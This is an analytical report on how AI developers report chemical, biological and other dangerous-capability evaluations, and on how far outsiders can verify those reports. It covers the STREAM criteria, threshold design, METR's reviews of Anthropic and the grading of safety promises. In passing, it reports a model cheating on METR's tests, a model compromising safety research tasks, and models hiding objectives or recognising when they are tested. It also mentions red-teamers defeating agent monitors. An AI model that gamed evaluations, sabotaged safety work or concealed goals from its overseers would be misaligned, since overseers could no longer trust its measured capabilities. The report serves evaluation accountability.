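*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on drafts.

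Every criterion has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part. A report gets 0.5 for meeting the minimum, 1 for also including all or most of the "full credit" part, and 0 otherwise. Graders score each test separately, except on interpretation, which they can score once for the whole report. They give no credit for details that appear only in another document, such as the paper that introduced the test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it misses full credit on any criterion.

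Two of the 28 criteria deal directly with what would prove a conclusion wrong.

| Criterion | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling a capability in or out | The developer states whether a score on this test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The developer also gives the score ranges, a short reason for them, and whether it chose them before or after running the test |
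| Falsification conditions | The developer states what results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion | The developer also states whether it registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party |

A rule-out threshold is a score below which the developer treats a dangerous capability as absent. McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example answer for an imaginary developer that tests its model with multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting lab work. The developer registered in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacked expert-level skill. It chose 60% because that was the average for undergraduates in science and engineering. It believed the test was much easier than helping with real lab work, so a model that couldn't match the undergraduates presumably couldn't give expert help either.

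This threshold works in only one direction. A score of 60% or more would be "minor evidence" that the model had the skill and would call for further testing, because a model could answer multiple-choice questions correctly without being much use in a lab. The imaginary developer also admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that probably wouldn't matter in most cases of misuse.

A rule-out threshold can also fail because of poor elicitation. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions for safety reasons and gets 55 of the other 60 right. It scores 55%, which is below the threshold, but it answered 92% of the questions it attempted correctly. Someone who got around the refusals would have an expert assistant. Under a separate STREAM criterion, developers disclose which safeguards were on during the test and how much refusals affected the results.

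STREAM grades how well tests are reported, not how good they are. For example, a developer can get the full point for its thresholds by admitting that it chose them after seeing the scores. A badly designed test could earn full marks on every criterion if the developer described all of its flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. Still, STREAM covers more of the argument than some other reporting formats. *Evaluation Cards*, for example, leaves out whether a score is good enough for safety, on the grounds that the answer depends on the jurisdiction and the use.

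### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalizing them.

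All three researchers had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. The companies published their reports before the standard existed, so the low scores don't mean anyone ignored it.

For this comparison the 28 criteria reduce to 23, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. A developer that combined the best practices from all three reports would have met 16 of the 23 at least partially, including 8 fully. No single report met as many. The best-reported test for Opus 4 met 11 of 23 criteria at least partially, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. For o3, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22.

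None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria on any test. Among other things, no company published an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

Some companies were closer than others to stating what result would prove their safety claims wrong. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" internally to flag when a model might have reached a danger level. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't say how they would combine, so a reader couldn't have predicted what the company would conclude if a model crossed four thresholds and missed five.

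Missing baselines cause a similar problem. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, which showed that it was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although on one test the humans took a harder version than the model did. Even so, performing about as well as experts suggests a quite different level of risk from improving on earlier Gemini models.

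### Two models with the same score

All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which SecureBio asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests OpenAI's models had not improved in this area.

SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In SecureBio's tests using that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling at 59% and could no longer register improvement. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used but not how the choice might affect the results. It was hardly hiding bad news, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI's version had a slightly different set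 of questions.

| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Identify all correct answers (SecureBio's later test) | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

The example also shows that a threshold can be useless even if a developer sets it in advance. Suppose OpenAI had promised to treat any model that scored above 65% on the easier format as dangerous. If the ceiling really is around 59%, no model could ever cross that threshold, however much it knew about virology. McCaslin and colleagues mention several biology tests on which scores level off well below 100%, partly because of errors in the questions. Graders can quickly check whether any model or person has ever scored above the threshold.

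A threshold also has to specify the test format. o3 would score above a 50% cutoff on the version OpenAI ran and below it on the version SecureBio recommends.

### Do the reports support their conclusions?

Reed and colleagues counted what the reports disclosed, whereas Stein-Perlman asks whether their evidence supports their conclusions. The table gives four of the examples other than o3's biology tests.

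| Company and topic | Conclusion | Evidence | What the company left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | The model doesn't yet "consistently or completely" help with the key bottlenecks | Six multiple-choice tests, and red-teaming without published details | Human scores, and any result that would change its mind |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4, biology | The model is below the thresholds of concern | Many test scores, often with thresholds | What most of the thresholds mean, and which tests decided the matter |
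| OpenAI, hacking | Its models can't "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges | Its Deep Research model solved 70% of them | What success rate would be sufficient |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, hacking | The model lacks dangerous capabilities | On three simulated networks, it did "generally" better than a predecessor that had passed two of them | The actual scores, and what they would need to be |

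The word "sufficiently" in OpenAI's conclusion about hacking implies a threshold without specifying it, so OpenAI could say that the models fell short at 70% or at 85%. Anthropic's evidence about the simulated networks is that a model outperforms its predecessor, but that is, if anything, a reason to think the model is more dangerous.

Anthropic had thresholds for its biology tests, but Stein-Perlman calls two of them "absurd" and argues that another was no longer valid. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it considered one set of biology questions saturated and that they could no longer rule out danger. In its Claude 4 report, it wrote that its models were below the threshold on those questions and didn't mention its earlier judgment. A grader who read only the later report would have credited Anthropic with a clear threshold and result.

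This criticism has limits. Stein-Perlman describes the examples of poor elicitation as "cherry-picked," because the companies disclose too little for a systematic study. A conclusion may also be true even if the report doesn't support it, and the companies may have had better evidence that they didn't publish. None of them seems to have replied to the post publicly. Stein-Perlman ends the post by asking companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them, and say what would change their minds. Stein-Perlman thinks that this part "should be easy," while better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort.

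### Judgments that rest on many pieces of evidence

A company could object that it never meant any single test to decide the matter. Its view of a model's biological risk might draw on multiple-choice tests, attacks by experts, trials with novices and conversations with government specialists, weighed differently for each model. Nobody knows how to convert a test score into a level of danger. SecureBio, which built the virology test, says in its *2025 in Review* that the link between test performance and real-world risk is an open question. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which looked at eight companies, found that public tests saturate quickly and that their implications for risk are uncertain. A company that tied its decision to a score of 60% on one of these tests could easily restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

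In this respect the objection seems right, and Reed and colleagues accept much of it. They write that companies may have good reasons for judging the evidence as a whole, and that such judgments are harder to register in advance. They propose that companies publish an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. The list wouldn't bind a company, which could change its interpretation later as long as it did so openly.

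McCaslin and colleagues show what this could look like in their model answer for the criterion on falsification conditions. Before testing, the imaginary developer tells the British and American government AI institutes that it will move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these five things happen:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological tests.
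- Novices who use the model do at least 30 percentage points better at a task.
- The red team gets past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in the threat for four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that the model needs stronger safeguards.

No single result decides the outcome under this rule, and the last of its five conditions is entirely a matter of judgment, but a reader can still tell what would have changed the conclusion. The rule isn't very good, since a model that gave novices enormous help and whose safeguards failed every time might meet only two of the conditions. Readers can spot this flaw only because the rule is written down.

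Uncertainty about what the scores mean also affects the safety conclusion. A doctor can diagnose a patient without a points system, but can usually name a finding that would have changed the diagnosis. If a company can't say what evidence would have led it to call a model dangerous, it is hard to see how it used evidence to conclude that the model was safe.

### Where things stand in late 2026

STREAM still appears to be at version 1, and nobody seems to have published a STREAM grading of a 2026 system card. Stein-Perlman last updated AI Safety Claims Analysis in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index, in which seven experts grade nine companies, is the closest recent substitute. Its reviewers found in July that thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks are rarely quantitative, so outsiders are unsure what evidence would trigger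 stronger safeguards.

The index also summarizes how companies justified their conclusions about particular models, and these justifications have improved somewhat. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below its "Critical" level for biology partly because the model scored below numerical thresholds, set in advance, on tests of autonomous lab work and design. Google DeepMind's reasoning has changed less. The company concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro still fails to give novel or "sufficiently complete and detailed" instructions for critical stages, but a reader can't tell how complete the instructions would have to be to count as sufficient.

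Anthropic often argues by comparing a new model with an earlier one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The comparison is falsifiable, because Opus 5 could have turned out to be more capable. But the safety argument is only as good as the earlier assessment of Fable 5. McCaslin and colleagues also warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which comparisons with ever stronger models hide how capable the models have become in absolute terms. For example, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.7 as "roughly similar" to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, but small increases across a series of such models could add up to a large one.

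Many companies have stopped claiming that their best models lack dangerous biological capabilities. In a follow-up post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now say their most powerful models might have them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. Companies can no longer cite low scores to support the old claim anyway, since SecureBio found in April 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all expert human scores on its question-and-answer tests.

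The claim to falsify is therefore more often that the safeguards are good enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge this, though some developers have set a numerical threshold. Stelling and colleagues quote one developer that will release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. A model that answered 6 in 100 would fail, although the number means little unless the testers tried hard to get around the refusals.

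OpenAI says that no GPT-5.6 model reaches its "High" level for AI self-improvement. That conclusion depends on testers being able to measure what the models can do. METR tried to measure the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, but the model cheated on the tests. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), METR did not consider any of its numbers a robust measurement, and it was unclear which kinds of cheating should count as failures. The same run could fall above or below a threshold depending on how testers settle that question.

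## Finding out whether outsiders can see the evidence

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2," as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The claim is precise enough that a measured speedup of 2.3 would have refuted it. But only Anthropic had the records needed to measure the speedup, so news stories such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) could repeat the claim but not check it.

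A grader can score verifiability separately from wording, in four steps:

1. List what a check would need. For most tests, this means the test items, the rules for grading answers, the exact model version, the settings (such as tools, number of attempts and safeguards) and access to the model or its records.
2. Mark each item 2 if it is public, 1 if a named outside reviewer has seen it, and 0 if the company has withheld it from everyone.
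3. Write down the reason the company gives for each item that isn't public, or "none" if it gives no reason.
4. Give the whole claim the lowest mark among the items that a check can't do without.

The fourth step uses the lowest mark because the items are only useful together. A public set of prompts doesn't help if nobody outside the company can run the model.

Outsiders can sometimes create a substitute for evidence that a publication leaves out. OpenAI's system card omits the biology prompts behind Astra's 82.9% refusal rate, but other biologists could write their own and send them to the public model. If Astra refused only 30% of them, the published figure would look doubtful, although OpenAI could reply that the new prompts were too different to compare. The grader should note a substitute like this next to the mark.

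### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar way to sort evidence for NeurIPS papers. For each safety claim on their list, a paper's authors would request one of three tiers of disclosure.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors must provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release wouldn't materially raise the risk of misuse or the security, privacy or legal risks | Prompts, code, grading rules, data or stand-ins for it, model version, and instructions for a rerun | Any ordinary scientific conclusion |
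| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a NeurIPS panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary, reasons for redactions, and a statement of what the reviewers covered | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't possible | A public statement of the claim and of why neither other tier would work | Background only |

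The third tier is the most demanding, because it makes authors narrow a claim when nobody else can review its evidence. They can still mention the test, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, or that the evidence supports releasing it. For example, "our model can't help anyone build a bioweapon" might become "we ran bioweapons tests that we can't share." Reviewers would check whether the tier fits the claim, since authors might otherwise claim secrecy to avoid the work of releasing evidence.

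The rule is harder to apply to a system card because nobody can reject one as NeurIPS can reject a paper, and a company has to decide whether to release its model even if it can publish very little. A grader can still narrow the claim for the company and assess the narrower version.

The restricted tier should probably be small. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest it might include live tests of whether a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But government institutes already see some of the most sensitive material. For example, the UK AI Security Institute received non-public information about GPT-5's safeguards. If a company claims that no outsider could look at its evidence, it should explain why a government tester with a security clearance couldn't.

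### Scoring redactions and outside reviewers

Scoring a report by counting its redactions rewards companies for leaving things out silently. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report had no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. A grader who counted redactions would have rated the section as fully open, even though the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarized.

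Readers do better to ask whether the conclusion depends on the missing material. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can mostly ignore the redactions.

An outside review should earn a 1 only if the company names the reviewer, the reviewer saw the evidence itself rather than a summary, and the reviewer was free to publish a disagreement. "External experts reviewed our findings" meets none of these conditions. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) would earn a 1, because METR read an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its published review covers the redactions made for the public version.

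Graders have good reasons not to penalize a company for redacting dangerous details. If they did, a company could raise its score by publishing prompts that help people make weapons, or by dropping the claim that those details support. Companies that test the most dangerous capabilities would also lose the most points, since they have the most to redact.

The verifiability mark should still be low in such cases, because the reader can't check the claim, however good the reason for withholding the evidence. The grader shouldn't treat a low mark as evidence of misconduct, so the sheet records the reason separately. A company that withholds an unpatched flaw and one that withholds an embarrassing score would both get a 0, but with very different reasons recorded. Confidential review is also available in most cases. STREAM, for example, lets a developer register its interpretation privately with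 a credible third party. Danger to the public therefore justifies a mark below 2 more often than it justifies a 0.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse. Disclosing training data or methods may well help a company's competitors, but it doesn't obviously harm the public. The two reasons can be hard to separate, since a company worried about an AI race could argue that helping its competitors go faster is dangerous.

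### What outsiders can rerun

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, and that leading developers' scores had fallen by nine points in a year. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for basic information about their models. No major developer adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the share of a test's material that was already in the model's training data. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. The overlap result is more useful here than the average score, which covers much more than safety testing.

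A comparison of individual system cards produced similar results. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It summarized the results in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The researchers assessed the documentation and did not test the models.

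They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some results depended on Anthropic's own testing software or evaluation methods. Others needed very large computing budgets, or settings that the public version of the model doesn't offer. Under the four steps, the claims would get different marks depending on the obstacle, because a rich competitor or a government could rerun an expensive test, but no outsider could rerun one that uses private software.

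When Simula published its summary, outsiders couldn't rerun even the easy tests. A US export-control order had barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic had shut them down for everyone to comply. Whether outsiders can verify a claim can therefore change after publication, so a grader should record the date of each mark.

CAISS's most serious criticism concerns results that Anthropic did publish. The card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at blocking prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. CAISS concluded that Anthropic had disclosed these declines quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. It called this the clearest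 sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence did.

"Seven times" could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 0.01% to 0.07%, and Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates. The headline needs its own entry because it claims more than the detailed results support. A grader who merged the two and scored only the details would miss this problem.

CAISS's comparison mostly favored Anthropic, which disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with others and about contamination, the leaking of test material into training data. CAISS also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination and had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. An outsider who ran those tasks might unknowingly measure the safeguard's effect. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5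 showed comparable declines in safety, so CAISS treats them as an industry-wide problem.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

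The terms of access were fairly generous. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

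METR had already been working inside Anthropic for two months on a different project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models or get the chance to.

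In one of two documents published on November 5, METR reviewed Anthropic's August claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR had read the private version of the August report, which was much less definite than the public one. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It thought the public report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

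The public claim could still be literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader in August had no way of knowing whether the actual figure was closer to 1.97 or 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

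In the other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. The August claim, by contrast, compared the speed of Anthropic's research with how fast it would go without AI.

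Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, it had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the categories it announced in October. Anthropic told METR that it meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

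A grader could fill in the sheet for METR's estimate like this:

| What a check needs | Mark | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in benchmark scores, including unreleased models | 2 | Public, as a combined index |
| Most of the evidence METR found most informative | 1 | METR, which can't publish it |
| Analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress | 1 | METR, which can't publish it |
| The unreleased models themselves | 0 | Anthropic only |

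METR reached its estimate without the unreleased models, so they aren't essential, and the claim gets a 1. The public evidence is too weak to establish the conclusion alone. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on the combined index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader with only this evidence couldn't rule out that progress had barely sped up. METR had more evidence, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

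Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

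A mark of 1 is only as reliable as the reviewer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some company employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

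METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic in public is some evidence against this. The evidence would be stronger if METR had disagreed about something with greater consequences for Anthropic. In its reviews of both the February and August sections, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the current catastrophic risk was low. Nobody has seen how the arrangement would work if METR thought Anthropic should stop using a model.

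Access also doesn't make a result repeatable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. A second team with the same access might have settled on 1.4 instead of 2, and the public couldn't tell which was right.

### What a reviewer learns that a reader can't

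The August report shows that a reviewer with access can compare what a company tells the public with what it says internally. The February report shows that such a reviewer can also catch errors in how a company summarizes its evidence. Anthropic had summarized a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, but METR (2026) found that the summary counted one missing answer as a "no." Someone grading only the published text would have given Anthropic credit for a definite result.

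METR had bigger complaints about the survey, including its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. So the conclusion was probably true even though the published argument for it was inadequate.

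Reviewers can also attack a safeguard, which can reveal vulnerabilities that they would miss by only reading about it. METR's *Updates* page describes a three-week exercise in which one of its employees tried to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

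However, METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks to cover one question at one company, while a grader can get through a system card in days and compare several companies. Text grading therefore seems most useful for choosing which claims to assess this closely. A good candidate would be a precise claim that matters to a release decision and has a verifiability mark of 0.

### Claims that tests may never settle

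If a company published every prompt, every answer and the model itself, outsiders could rerun all of its behavioral tests, which examine what a model does rather than how it works inside. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some safety claims would still be unverified. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides such an objective whenever it is being tested would leave the same record as a model that never had one.

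They think behavioral tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, or to put limits on how biased it might be. They object only to using such tests to support certain claims of absence, such as that a model isn't deceptive.

The argument is easiest to assess with the same kind of odds calculation that Kaur uses for red-teaming. Suppose a model with a hidden objective gives itself away in a fraction *s* of tests, and an honest model never looks guilty. After *n* clean tests, the odds that the model has a hidden objective shrink by a factor of

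(1 − s)ⁿ

If concealment is perfect, *s* is 0 and the factor is 1, so even a million clean tests provide no evidence. Seth and Sankarapu are right about this case. If the model slips once in 1,000 tests on average, 5,000 clean tests cut the odds about 150-fold. If it slips once in 100,000, the same tests cut them by only 5%. These figures treat the tests as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

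Behavioral tests can therefore provide evidence against hidden objectives, contrary to a strong reading of the argument. How much evidence a clean record provides depends on *s*, which nobody knows and which can't be estimated from the record itself. The value of *s* presumably falls as models get better at recognizing tests. In Apollo's tests, Astra's outputs often included suspicions that it was being tested, and a model whose outputs left them out would be harder to catch.

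Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the models as well. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is impressive, but if only 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe this accurate would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive response it caught. A probe that detects known kinds of deception might also miss others.

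They also cite a game in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with access to the data and tools for examining the model's internals clearly outperformed a team with neither, so the game doesn't show how much the tools helped. The model in the game also had an objective to find, and failing to find one in a real model would be much harder to interpret. Seth and Sankarapu think these methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap.

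A fully disclosed claim can therefore earn a verifiability mark of 2 even if its conclusion remains unproved. A grader should add a note when a claim that something is absent rests only on behavioral tests. Companies could also claim that their AI agents couldn't do serious harm without being caught, whatever the agents' objectives. METR's proposals for risk assessment include this question, and outsiders can test the claim by acting as a hostile agent. The test depends on the skill of those outsiders, who may be less inventive than the model.

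## Grading promises and tracking how their wording changes

A reader can check a test result on the day a company publishes it, but a promise only once its date or trigger has arrived. Until then, the most a grader can do is ask whether anyone would notice if the company broke it. Five questions cover most of this:

1. Who has to act?
2. What do they have to do?
3. By when?
4. What event, if any, starts the duty?
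5. What would count as a breach, and who could see it?

The answers can vary a lot within one document. The table paraphrases four promises from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

| Anthropic's promise | Deadline | Trigger | What would be a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will publish a risk report every three to six months | Six months | None needed | Six months without a report, which anyone could see |
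| It will share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees | None | A final report | Fewer than 200 recipients, which only insiders could count |
| It will publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed | 30 days | Anthropic's own determination | A late analysis, but outsiders don't know when the 30 days began |
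| It will strive not to make its safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them | None | A change to the goals | A change made for that reason, so a critic would have to prove a motive |

The promise to publish risk reports is the easiest to check, because anyone could see if a deadline passed without a report. The 30-day promise also sets a specific time limit, but Anthropic decides when the 30 days begin. If it took two months to reach a decision about a model, it could publish three months after the first warning signs and still meet the limit.

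Graders can easily overlook whether a promise says who has to act. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils with a role in governing risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company replaced them in version 3.0 with an "appropriate governance function." This makes it hard for a journalist to ask whether the responsible body has met.

### From "must" to "may"

Zhu, who studies how AI companies revise their safety frameworks, sorts the wording of promises into four levels of obligation, from strongest to weakest:

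- must, will, commit to, or a plain description of practice, such as "we test every model"
- intend to, aim to, expect to
- may, could, consider
- recommend, encourage

Plain descriptions count at the top level because, in a policy document, "we do this" normally means that the company will keep doing it.

Small edits can move a promise far down this scale. Google DeepMind once wrote that a model's safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" and through changes in its view of the threats. In the next version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary," which drops the promise from the top level to the third. In 2025, xAI similarly changed a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify."

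The strength of the verb and the precision of the promise are separate matters. "We will take appropriate measures" is at the top level for verb strength, but nobody could show that a company had broken it. "We aim to publish our results by March 1" is weaker, but anyone could check on March 2 whether the results were out. A grader should therefore record the level next to the answers to the five questions, so that a promise with no content doesn't get credit for its firm verb.

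### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as red-teaming, security and watermarking. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept them. The commitments didn't include criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the commitments, and worked out the pass criteria themselves. For example, a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

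The researchers used only information that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 decisions. They agreed on 75.6% of these and settled the rest in discussion with the others.

On average, companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30, or 83%, and Apple came last with 13%, though Apple had signed about a year after most of the others. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9% for this average, but the company scores fit the lower figure.)

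A zero in this study means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Silence is easiest to excuse on security, because a company may not want to describe its defenses to potential attackers. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible.

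The points companies earned can also be misleading. The highest average was 92%, for watermarking and other ways to trace AI-made audio and images, but half of the companies passed without doing anything because they don't make audio or image models. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, because the commitment's wording was little more than "protecting children."

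Vague wording can raise or lower a company's score. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. With slightly different criteria, many more might have passed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies could publish a report six months after making a commitment. With both changes, the people who write the promise would decide what counts as a breach, rather than the researchers.

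### Twelve frameworks on 65 criteria

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of action, while Stelling and colleagues scored the promises themselves, using 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving "we may consider" a lower score than "we will."

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

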